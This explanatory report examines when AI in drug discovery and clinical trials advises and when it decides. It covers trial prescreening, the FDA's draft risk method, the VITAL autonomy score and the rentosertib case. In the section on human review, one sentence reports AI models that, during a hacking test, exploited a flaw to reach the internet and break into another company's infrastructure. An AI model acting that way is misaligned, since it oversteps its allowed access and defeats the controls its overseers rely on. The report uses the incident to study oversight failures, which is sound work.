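# Human and automated decisions in AI-assisted drug discovery and clinical research

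## What is the difference between an AI that advises and an AI that decides?

Drug discovery is the search for a substance that treats a disease, and clinical research is the testing of that substance in people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in both, to propose proteins for a drug to act on, design molecules, search hospital records for people who could join a trial, and analyze the tissue samples that trials collect. Sometimes a researcher weighs the output before deciding, and sometimes the output takes effect without anyone looking at the individual case.

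Whether an AI advises or decides depends mostly on what people do with its output. The same program, with the same accuracy, can advise in one hospital and decide in another.

### The route of a drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, and colleagues test the promising ones in the laboratory and in animals. Trials in people follow. Phase I looks mainly at safety and dose, phase II at early signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with a standard treatment or a placebo in a larger group. The company then applies for approval, and safety monitoring continues for as long as patients take the drug. The University of Cincinnati's *What Are the 5 Stages of Drug Development?* (2024) gives an average of 10 to 15 years from discovery to patient.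 Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy group, estimates 8.5 years from early laboratory work to approval.

People make thousands of decisions along the way. The table picks one for each stage.

| Stage | A typical decision | Who makes it today | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Which protein to pursue | Research leaders in a company or university | Years of work on a protein that does not drive the disease |
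| Molecule | Which compounds to make and test | Chemists and their project leader | Wasted laboratory work, or a good compound that nobody ever makes |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Whether the evidence justifies a first dose in a person | The company, subject to a regulator and an ethics committee | Injury to volunteers, or the loss of a useful drug |
| Trials | Whether a particular patient may join | The investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at that hospital | A patient exposed to a drug that is unsafe for them, or a suitable patient whom nobody invites |
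| Approval | Whether the drug may go on sale | The regulator | A harmful or useless drug on the market, or a long wait for a good one |
| Safety monitoring | Whether a run of reports calls for a warning | The regulator and the company | Continued harm to people taking the drug |

Few of these decisions rest with one party alone. In the United States, review teams at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the data and approve or refuse a drug. But they may ask for more studies first, and the developer can then choose to abandon the drug, according to Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida. For trials, the good clinical practice guideline from ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, requires an ethics committee to approve the plan beforehand. It also gives a qualified physician overall responsibility for medical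 decisions about participants.

A mistaken approval is also usually easier to notice than a mistaken rejection. After a mistaken approval, the compound fails in the laboratory or the patient falls ill, whereas a compound that nobody makes produces no data. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) cites an estimate that each day lost in drug development costs about $40,000, which helps to explain why companies want software to take over some of the work.

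### Recommendation, authorisation and execution

People use the word "decision" loosely for three different acts. Someone proposes a course of action (recommendation), someone with the right to do so commits to it (authorisation), and someone carries it out (execution). For example, a chemist suggests a compound, the project leader approves it, and a technician makes it.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) drew a similar distinction in economics, dividing the decision process into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. In their account, the people who initiate a decision typically also implement it, while ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". They argued that when managers do not bear the financial results of their choices, as in a large company with outside shareholders, the organisation survives partly because it gives decision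 control to others. A program bears no results, so the argument for separate control applies to it at least as strongly.

Engineers made a similar division by classifying what machines do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing that action. A designer can automate one function heavily and leave another to a person. For AI systems that act through software tools, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution.

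Decision support and automated decision-makers differ in who authorises the decision. Decision support is AI output that a person weighs before making the decision. An automated decision-maker is a system whose output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case.

Who carries out a decision does not determine who made it, though people tend to assume it does. A program that books a scan after a doctor has approved it is carrying out the doctor's decision. But when a hospital employee phones every patient a program has selected and no others, the program has chosen who gets called, even though the only visible actor is human.

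AI agents make the division between advising and deciding harder to see. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools or laboratory equipment. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if, for example, its intermediate results shape its next steps or it queries outside databases as it works. A person may authorise an agent's goal and check the end result without seeing the choices in between. Most of the research Xu and colleagues reviewed, up to October 2025, tested agents in benchmarks and controlled evaluations rather than in clinics.

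### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the person ratifies decisions in the first arrangement and only monitors them in the second.

Some sources use these terms less strictly. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name both approaches and a third, human-in-command, in which people decide whether, when and how to use the system. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online text that sets out the guidelines' definitions, describes human-in-the-loop as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle, which it says is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Because a capability is weaker than a requirement, a hospital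 where staff could stop any decision but never do would meet this definition and fail the stricter one.

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft of European rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, uses the term for a model that gives input to a human operator's decision. Under the draft, a manufacturer that has tested such a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the decision should also monitor the operator's performance. That seems right, because if the safety of the process depends on the operator catching errors, whether the operator does catch them needs checking like any other part of the process.

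### One patient list, three versions

Suppose a hospital is running a phase I trial of a drug for pancreatic cancer. Before contacting patients, the hospital checks patient records for people who may be eligible. This step is called prescreening, and research staff typically do it by hand. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) gives a realistic set of criteria for such a trial: a confirmed diagnosis within the past six months, an age between 18 and 80, the ability to carry on daily life with little restriction, and four blood values within set limits. Staff then contact the likely candidates, who give consent and go through formal screening, with a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans.

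Being identified as eligible for a trial matters a great deal to a patient. Kern reports that fewer than 8% of eligible cancer patients enrol in trials, although 55% to 80% of those staff identify and invite say yes. Low enrolment also harms trials. In one analysis of terminated trials that Kern cites, 57% had closed because too few patients joined.

Let the hospital have 300 cancer patients on its books, and let it buy software to help the trial coordinator, the member of staff who does the prescreening. (The numbers are invented.)

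The listing version reads all 300 records and lists 40 possible matches. The coordinator checks those 40 and still goes through the other 260, using the list as a second opinion. This is decision support with a human in the loop, because the software recommends and the coordinator authorises for every patient. It saves hardly any time, so the hospital has a reason to automate more of the work.

The ranking version lists all 300 patients from most to least likely match and removes nobody. The coordinator starts at the top and has time to review ten records that afternoon, so a person makes the decision for those ten patients. The ranking decides for the other 290, who receive no invitation and whose records no person has considered.

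The removal version deletes the 260 patients it scores as unsuitable and shows the coordinator the remaining 40. The coordinator reads all 40 with care, the investigator confirms each candidate, and formal screening follows. Everyone involved can truthfully say that a doctor approved every patient in the trial. But the software recommended, authorised and carried out the exclusion of the other 260 at the same moment. Wójcik and colleagues write that there is "no human decision at all" for patients whom a model silently excludes. Nobody at the hospital would call the program a decision-maker, and the coordinator thinks of it simply as the list of patients to review.

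The later checks do not correct this, because they cover only the patients the software includes. If it wrongly includes someone, the coordinator, the investigator or the formal screening can still catch the error; by Kern's figures, about a quarter of the patients who reach formal screening turn out not to qualify. Wójcik and colleagues call a wrongly excluded patient a "largely invisible" loss, whereas enrolling an ineligible patient counts as a major breach of the trial's protocol. Inspectors look for such breaches, so hospitals have good reason to guard against them first.

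Kern's own work shows that a wrong exclusion can have an ordinary cause. Kern built a prescreening program, TrialTriage, and tested it on invented patients. In one batch of 30, its results disagreed with the answer key in more than half the cases. Its rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", which some case descriptions used for the same disease. Kern found the fault and fixed it because there was an answer key, but a hospital has none for the patients its software removes.

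The hospital could keep the time savings and still involve a person in excluding patients. TrialTriage does this with a human-in-the-loop design. It sends the investigator separate lists of eligible, ineligible and ambiguous patients and requests approval of all the classifications, so someone at least sees the rejected patients. Alternatively, in a human-on-the-loop design, the software could remove patients at once and log each removal with the reason, and the coordinator could restore anyone from the log. This works only if the coordinator reads the log in time. Kern cites evidence that when processing took 48 hours after a scan had shown the cancer advancing, 20% of patients had started another treatment before word of the trial came, so checking the log once a week would be too late for some patients.

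### Who may say no, and who could

A vendor could sell all three versions as "decision support" and state accurately in the manual that the final decision rests with the investigator. Under the ICH guideline, investigators may delegate tasks but keep overall responsibility, and Wójcik and colleagues stress that no one can delegate the determination of eligibility to a system. The investigator's formal responsibility is therefore the same whether the coordinator reads 300 records or ten.

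An AI that advises and an AI that decides differ in the kind of authority they have. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Someone who may reject an AI's output has formal authority over the decision, but real authority lies with whoever could notice a reason to reject it.

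Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. The principal learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which is worth on average only a fraction *α* of *B*, because the two do not want quite the same thing. Learning costs her effort, *g*(*E*). Her expected gain is therefore

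*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · *α* · *B* − *g*(*E*).

If *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, then out of 100 decisions the principal makes 10 herself and approves 81 on the subordinate's word, though she could overrule any of them. She does nothing in the remaining 9, where neither of them knows enough.

The principal is behaving sensibly when she approves a proposal unread. As long as *α* is above zero, approving it is better for her than rejecting it or picking an alternative blindly. So she need not be lazy to rubber-stamp proposals, and telling her to take her responsibility seriously will not change much if she still has no time to read them. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and both are common at a busy trial site.

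The model fits software imperfectly. A program has no career to advance, so *α* has to stand for something else, such as the gap between the program's criteria and what the investigator would want for this patient. Aghion and Tirole's principal also receives a proposal, which the principal can refuse. In the version of the patient list where the program removes patients, the investigator never receives a proposal to exclude anyone and so cannot refuse it.

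Still, a possible measure based on the model is the number of cases in which a person had enough information to object before the outcome took effect. In the invented hospital, that is 300 patients with the listing version, 40 with the removal version and 10 with the ranking version. The ranking version left the fewest patients to human judgement, even though it never removed anyone and looks much milder than the removal version.

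## How is a particular system placed between advising and deciding?

Counting the cases in which a person could have objected, as with the invented hospital's patient list, works only once a system is running. Companies and regulators have to judge earlier, before anyone knows how many records a coordinator will review in an afternoon. The FDA has proposed a method that compares an AI model's output with the other evidence behind a decision. A group drawn mostly from industry has proposed VITAL, which gives AI agents a numerical risk score. Both methods are used to work out how much testing a system needs, which depends partly on its place between advising and deciding.

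### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, meaning its role and scope: what it predicts, how people will use the output, and what other evidence will count.
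3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

Steps 2 and 3 determine where a system falls between advising and deciding. The company rates model influence and decision consequence independently, and model risk rises with either. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely an adverse outcome would be if the answer to the question were wrong. Because the risk depends on the use rather than the model itself, the same model can be high-risk in one study and low-risk in another.

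The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the results showed that some had been at low risk. The developer now wants to use a model to estimate each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to monitor low-risk participants as outpatients after the dose. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. The model's output alone would determine who stays in hospital, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly.

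This model is an automated decision-maker. The FDA does not rule it out but asks for more evidence. The agency may want full details of a high-risk model's design, training data and tests, with stricter performance criteria, but it may ask for very little for some low-risk models.

In a second invented example, a camera system with AI checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable Drug B. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. The FDA therefore rates the influence as low and the risk as medium. The influence rating seems slightly too low, because a sample will reveal a filling line that has drifted but will rarely include a single bad vial that the camera missed.

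In the vial example, a separate measurement lowered the model's influence, without anyone having to look at the AI's output and agree with it. By the same reasoning, a doctor who examined each Drug A participant before deciding would lower the model's influence, because the examination provides evidence that the model did not supply. A doctor who only read "low risk" on a screen and signed the discharge would add no evidence, so the influence should stay high. The FDA does not work through such a case, but in step 4 it asks developers whose model has a human in the loop to test the human and the model as a team.

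Neither doctor's involvement would change the decision consequence rating. The FDA wants companies to rate it without regard to how they use the model, so a company cannot argue that a wrong discharge matters less because somebody checks the model's output.

If the evidence for the model turns out too weak, Step 7 allows the developer to test more rigorously, add data or controls, change the modelling approach, or give up the proposed use. The developer can also reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence. For Drug A, that might mean adding a doctor's examination, which would move the model from deciding towards advising.

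### Still a draft, and silent on discovery

The FDA had not issued a final version of the draft guidance by late October 2026. Its *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists the drug guidances added between 12 January and 20 October, and this one is not among them. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the FDA's page for drug companies, still describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* calls it "still pending finalization". A web hub that the FDA (2026) updated in mid-November still links drug developers to that page. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported in July that the FDA's drug centre was also planning guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

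Even a final version would only set out the agency's current thinking. It would not bind anyone, and a company could take another route that satisfied the law. Companies still have good reason to read it, because the same agency will judge their applications. The drug centre handled over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

The FDA's guidance excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, for example by allocating staff or drafting documents, as long as it does not harm patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A program could choose the protein a company works on for the next five years, with nobody reviewing the choice, and the FDA's method would not apply. This makes sense for a regulator, because later tests in animals and people can stop a bad compound before it reaches patients. But the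 method does not help a research director decide how far to trust such a program.

Prescreening is a harder case because a program that sorts hospital records can affect a trial's results, even though it looks like an efficiency measure. If it keeps missing one kind of patient, the results may not hold for those patients. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure whether they fall within the scope of its guidance to ask early.

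### VITAL's ladder and score

The FDA's method is hard to apply to an AI agent, because an agent contributes to a decision through a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) present a framework for validating agents in drug development. They work at the drug company AstraZeneca, the trial-services company IQVIA, the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, and AstraZeneca funded the project. They found that only five of the 113 sources they reviewed discussed the limits of an agent's autonomy or the points at which a person must give approval.

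VITAL has four layers: define the context and risk, set up basic controls, test the agent's behaviour, and document the evidence. The score is part of the first layer and determines how much the other three require. An assessor begins by placing the system on a ten-rung ladder.

| Rung | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Searching the text of a trial protocol |
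| A2 | Summarises without judging | Extracting the schedule of visits |
| A3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Showing that a protocol involves many procedures |
| A4 | Applies fixed rules or thresholds | Scoring how burdensome a protocol is |
| A5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranking candidates for the outcome a trial will measure |
| A6 | Recommends, adapting to several signals from the context | Ranking hospitals by location, staffing and competing trials |
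| A7 | Carries out pre-approved actions within set limits | Sending follow-up messages to trial sites |
| A8 | Plans how to reach a goal and carries out the steps | Working through open findings from trial monitoring until they are closed |
| A9 | Balances competing objectives | Dividing monitoring effort between cost, speed and risk |
| A10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Feasibility scoring that updates itself |

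Half-steps are possible when a system falls between two neighbouring rungs. The assessor then multiplies the rung, *A*, by three factors to get the risk score, *R*:

*R* = *A* × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | (not used) |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Harder to understand and contest | (not used) |
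| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects eligibility | Direct care or safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is Low, from 5 up to 10 Moderate, from 10 up to 20 High, from 20 up to 35 Very High, and above that Critical. A patient floor rule then sets a minimum rating, whatever the score, for systems whose outcomes closely affect patients. A system that affects eligibility is rated at least High. One involved in direct care or safety-critical action is rated at least Very High, or Critical if it is at A7 or above.

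Burugupalli and colleagues work through four examples, two of them based on real AstraZeneca systems. One of these two is an agent for epidemiology, which studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. The agent plans the analysis, defines a group of patients, queries databases that it can read but not alter, runs the statistics and writes a report. People approve the research question, the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. The agent gets A8 because it plans and carries out a sequence of steps towards a goal. Reversibility and transparency are both 1.0, since people can reject the analysis and run it again, and the agent leaves a full record. Patient impact is 1.25, because the results may indirectly influence what the company develops. So *R* = 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is only just High.

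This agent starts nothing outside its own analysis, and people approve its work at four points. It is decision support, but it ranks one level above the A7 software that sends messages on its own. An A9 system that helps design trials also ranks above that software, although it is only allowed to recommend. Its score is 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, or Very High.

The ladder only partly tracks the difference between advising and deciding. The step from A6 to A7 marks the point where a system's output starts to take effect by itself. Above that step, the rungs measure how much a system plans, weighs options and learns, and a system there may either advise or decide. The extra caution is justified because an agent that weighs cost against patient burden has made a value judgement before any reviewer sees its recommendation. But to find out who decides, a reader needs the description of the workflow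 as well as the rung.

### Why human review does not lower the score

The epidemiology agent's four approval points do not lower its initial risk score. Burugupalli and colleagues score the risk before counting any controls, and they treat human review as a control, like restricted permissions or activity logs. The company works out the remaining risk once the controls are in place.

The reason is that human review can fail. Reviewers have too much to read, lack information, or come in at the wrong moment, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. If a company lowered the score at the start to account for the reviewer, it would have to do less testing, including less testing of whether the reviewer catches errors. It would be assuming that review works and using that assumption to avoid checking. VITAL therefore includes tests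 of the review itself, including when the reviewer steps in and what information the reviewer has at that point.

This differs from the vial example, in which the FDA took the batch sampling into account before it determined the risk. The difference is partly defensible, because measuring a vial does not depend on the camera's result, whereas a reviewer usually starts from the AI's answer.

VITAL's own separation is incomplete, however, because the definition of A5 already includes a person who decides. An assessor who puts a system at A5 has therefore counted the human before doing any multiplication. Burugupalli and colleagues partly deal with this by scoring *effective* autonomy, which covers whatever the system could plausibly do if its controls failed, rather than only what the normal workflow permits. They cite a 2026 incident as evidence that such controls can fail. During an internal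 test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

Suppose the vendor sells the hospital a single program with a setting that automatically hides unsuitable patients. If any user or a software update can turn that setting on, the program arguably belongs at A7, even while the coordinator still reads all 300 records.

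### Scoring the patient list

The values below are illustrative, because Burugupalli and colleagues did not score prescreening software. They compare the listing version of the hospital's software, where the coordinator still reads every record, with the removal version, which removes 260 patients without anyone reading their records.

The listing version recommends and a person decides, so it gets A5. Its output is easy to disregard (1.0), partly explainable (1.25), and concerns eligibility (1.5). The score is 5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 9.4, which is Moderate, but the floor rule raises the program's rating to High.

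The removal version carries out an action that the hospital approved in advance, so it gets A7. Its reversibility is 1.5, because the hospital is unlikely to find a wrongly removed patient in time. The other factors are unchanged. The score is 7 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 19.7, which is also High.

The score has more than doubled, but the category has not changed. Since the category sets the minimum evidence, the hospital could go from advice to unseen removal and need only the same minimum evidence as before. In all four of their examples, Burugupalli and colleagues call for a new validation after a material change in intended use, but that validation would take place at the old level.

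One cause is that the removal version falls 0.3 short of Very High. The floor rule matters more, because once eligibility is at stake, every system scoring below 20 counts as High, even a plain search tool at A1 with a score of 1.5. In direct care, by contrast, a system that advises is at least Very High and one that acts is Critical, so the step from A6 to A7 can change the category by itself. In effect, Burugupalli and colleagues distinguish advice from action for patients whom a system might injure, but not for patients whom it might exclude. The uncertain benefit of a phase I trial is some reason to treat exclusion as the smaller harm, though exclusion is also harder to detect.

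The flat category still has an advantage. If advice earned a lower category, vendors would have a strong incentive to label the ranking version as advice, even though it decides the matter for most patients. The floor rule removes that incentive. The drawback is that a hospital that pays a coordinator to read all 300 records doesn't get a lower category either.

The FDA's two ratings work better for the patient list. The decision is the same in every version, so the consequence rating stays the same and only the influence rating changes. In the listing version, the coordinator's reading of each record provides independent evidence, so the influence is low. In the removal version, the program supplies the only evidence about the 260 patients it deletes, so the influence is high and the model risk rises. The ranking version also has high influence over the 290 patients whose records nobody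 reads, although it would remain an A5 adviser on VITAL's ladder. However, the assessor has to think to ask about the unread records, which a vendor's product description is unlikely to mention.

For generative AI in medical devices, the FDA has proposed a scheme more like VITAL. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the agency's discussion paper by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, describes two axes: how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The independence axis would separate the listing version from the removal version. Whether it would also treat the ranking version as acting independently depends on whether "acting" includes producing a list that nobody reads to the end.

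### How firm are the numbers?

The decimals in VITAL suggest more precision than the method has. Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative. They chose the values to spread the examples across the categories and did not derive them from data on how often such systems fail. They tried two other sets of multipliers, one moderately expanded and one compressed. With the compressed set, the epidemiology agent fell from High to Moderate and the trial-design system fell from Very High to High. The highest- and lowest-scoring systems were the same under all three sets, so the method seems better at ranking systems than at assigning them to categories.

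Running the patient list through the same three sets gives the following. (The table assumes that the floor rule continues to apply to anything that affects eligibility.)

| Multipliers | Listing version | Removal version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4, raised to High | 19.7, High |
| Moderately expanded | 10.5, High | 22.7, Very High |
| Compressed | 6.9, raised to High | 12.0, High |

With the expanded set, crossing from advice to action changes the category. That it stayed the same in the original calculation depended a good deal on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Burugupalli and colleagues invite each organisation to adjust the multipliers and thresholds to its own risk tolerance. This is practical, but it also lets a company that dislikes a result choose a milder scale.

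More fundamentally, multiplying by the rung treats A8 as exactly twice as risky as A4, but nobody has shown that the rungs are evenly spaced. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the factors may also interact. For instance, poor transparency probably matters more when an action is hard to undo than when the output is only advice, and fixed multipliers cannot represent that. The researchers recommend using the score as a decision aid.

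Nobody has yet measured whether two assessors would give the same system the same score, and one published example suggests they might not. Burugupalli and colleagues score an AstraZeneca system that ranks hospitals as possible trial sites at 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, or Moderate. But they also give ranking sites by signals such as staffing and competing trials as an example of A6, which would make the first value 6. They assume no plausible patient impact, although the choice of hospitals affects which patients live near enough to join, and they give a system that proposes remedies for slow enrolment a 1.25 on similar grounds. A second assessor might correct those two values and also judge that passing over a hospital at this stage would be only partly recoverable. These three small changes would raise the score to 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7, or High.

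The FDA's method doesn't use decimal scores, but it relies on judgement just as much. As a safeguard, the agency urges companies to discuss the risk rating with it before they start on the evidence, so that a second party sees the judgement. For VITAL, Burugupalli and colleagues plan a study of 12 to 18 months in which independent assessors will rate the same three to five AI agents. It is to run in at least two organisations, AstraZeneca and IQVIA. Both employ people who wrote the framework, so agreement there would not show that a hospital and a software vendor, with different interests and no shared training, would reach the same score.

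## Which drug discovery decisions have been handed to AI, and which do people still make?

The FDA's draft guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, so companies decide for themselves how much of it to leave to software. So far, they have mainly used software to rule out nearly all the possible proteins and molecules. People choose among the remaining few, then decide which compounds to make, how to test them and whether one is ready to be given to patients. Some researchers want software to make most of those choices too.

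### Who chooses in the design cycle

Once a team has a target, its chemists repeatedly design a batch of molecules, make them, test them in the laboratory, and analyse the results to design the next batch. Niazi (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* that a project often needs hundreds of variants, because potency, selectivity, safety and the drug's passage through the body all have to improve together.

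In the design step, a program generates new structures and rates them with a scoring function, the formula it is built to maximise. People choose the target and decide what the formula rewards, and chemists can correct the program between rounds. But the program discards low-scoring structures by itself, usually far more than a chemist could read. It therefore makes the decision on those structures, even in a company that describes it as an assistant.

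At the make step, a chemist usually decides which of the surviving designs are worth the cost of synthesis, though software can rank them by how easy they look to make and plan a route. The final list is short. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company that designs drugs with AI, reports making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

The choice of test gets less attention than the choice of molecule, although it determines what counts as success. Ventura (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, describes a program that searched about 36 million protein segments for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that kill breast cancer cells. Researchers tested just over 100 of the peptides it selected. Fifteen worked, and three of those seemed to spare some types of healthy cell. Tests on more breast cell lines then showed that it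 was hard to distinguish peptides that target tumours from those that damage cell membranes in general. Ventura advises building tests on normal cells into the objective from the start. A person has to make that decision, because the program searches only for what its objective specifies.

When the results come in, software can fit a model to them and suggest the next batch to test. People decide whether to run another round, which fault to fix first, and when to abandon the project.

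### Rentosertib, decision by decision

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico credits its software with finding the drug's target and designing the molecule, and no other drug with both steps credited to AI has gone further in trials. Its development is a fairly good example of what "designed by AI" covers.

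The target came from PandaOmics, a program that Insilico also sells. It combined data on gene activity in patients' tissue with papers, patents, grants and trial records, and ranked proteins by how promising they looked. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, a post by the company's researchers, the program produced 20 targets for validation and the team chose one for thorough investigation. That target was TNIK, a protein that the program had ranked first and that is linked to several processes that drive scarring.

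Nobody had studied TNIK as a target in IPF before, and the post gives this as a reason for its high rank. The program ranked novel targets higher because people wanted a novel target. The researchers had also restricted the search to one family of proteins, the kinases, and to targets that a small molecule could reach. Other settings would have produced a different list. Still, the team considered 20 candidates, and the program excluded everything ranked below them, much as the ranking version of the hospital's software did with 290 patients. Unlike a patient, a protein has no claim to be considered, and the people harmed by a wrong exclusion are future patients, whom nobody can identify.

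The team ran 30 generative models in parallel to design the molecule. Scientists chose the site on TNIK where the drug should bind, specified some of the contacts it should make there, and gave feedback between rounds. The first designs were potent but not yet usable as drugs. The company's own tests showed that they dissolved poorly, that the liver would probably clear them too fast, and that they blocked enzymes that break down other medicines.

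Company researchers differ on who made the lead more soluble. The post credits the generative software. But Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi (2026), in *From Prompt to Drug*, report that chemists sometimes improved solubility and resistance to metabolism by hand, and they cite the paper on rentosertib's own chemistry for this. They add that generative models had at times proposed structures that were impractical to make or conflicted with what chemists already knew, so experts had to filter the output. *Predictive, Not Prescriptive*, a sceptical post about AI-designed drugs in general, argues that even the most celebrated AI pipelines "quietly rely on extensive human scaffolding". That seems about right for rentosertib, though the software clearly contributed too, by proposing a target that the field had passed over.

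The team took about 18 months to go from the target, in 2019, to a compound ready for formal preclinical development in early 2021. Niazi gives 18 months as the time to phase II, which is too short because the phase II trials did not begin enrolling patients until the summer of 2023.

In the trials, people made the important decisions. Insilico uses a program called inClinico to predict trial outcomes, but Zhavoronkov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet externally validated such programs as guides to trial design. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase IIa trial, which had 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The investigators randomly assigned patients to 12 weeks of a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving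 which treatment. Patients stayed on their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The rarer ones included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

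A gap of 119 mL is encouraging in a disease where lung function normally only declines. But each group had about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could shift the average substantially, and 12 weeks is a short trial. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", although cough scores improved at the highest dose. An October 2026 review, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, still said the drug's importance depends on confirmation that it works.

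A phase III trial now under way will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient. Success would show that the target and the molecule were good choices, but not how much the software contributed, because no second team of chemists worked on the same problem without it.

### The case for taking people out

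Zhavoronkov and colleagues want to automate much more than the rentosertib project did. In their "prompt-to-drug" proposal, a scientist types a single request, such as one for an IPF drug, and a controlling AI model plans and runs the whole programme using teams of AI agents. Biology agents run automated laboratories and nominate targets, chemistry agents design and refine molecules, and clinical agents pick the patient groups and trial designs most likely to succeed. After each important result, the controller checks the plan against competitors' work and revises it. The scientist gets back a tested drug candidate with plans for its trials and for monitoring after approval.

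Some researchers argue that people should interact with the system as little as possible, because people introduce errors, bias and delay. They suggest using humanoid robots to operate old laboratory equipment that needs hands, and they call this arrangement "humanoid-in-the-loop".

The most convincing argument for automation is that it would reduce delays. When a team has found its first active compound and wants to try similar ones, a scientist uses one program to search the company's collection and suppliers' catalogues, several more to rank the results, and separate programs to order compounds, request tests and retrieve the data. Few scientists can use all of them, so the work waits for colleagues. Hardly any of this waiting involves judgement, so a company could automate all the handovers without giving up any decisions. Insilico reports taking an average of 12 to 18 months to reach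 a preclinical candidate, against 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods, but this is the company's own comparison, and it does not separate the effect of faster handovers from that of better choices.

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of LabOS, which develops AI for laboratories, supports the argument that automation reduces error. Cong told the trade magazine GEN about a 2016 survey of some 1,500 scientists, in which about 70% had failed to replicate other people's experiments and half had failed to replicate their own. The causes are often small, such as a skipped step or a wrong temperature. A machine that repeats a protocol exactly and records every detail should fail less often. But this is a reason to have machines carry out experiments, and it has little bearing on who should choose them.

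The argument from bias is weaker, because a program learns from data that people collected. People do favour familiar targets, and TNIK may be an example of what they miss. But Niazi warns that the biological data sets used to select targets underrepresent non-Western populations, so a program's choice of target can reflect that gap. The preference for novelty that helped TNIK get selected also came from people, and the software applies it to every protein in the search.

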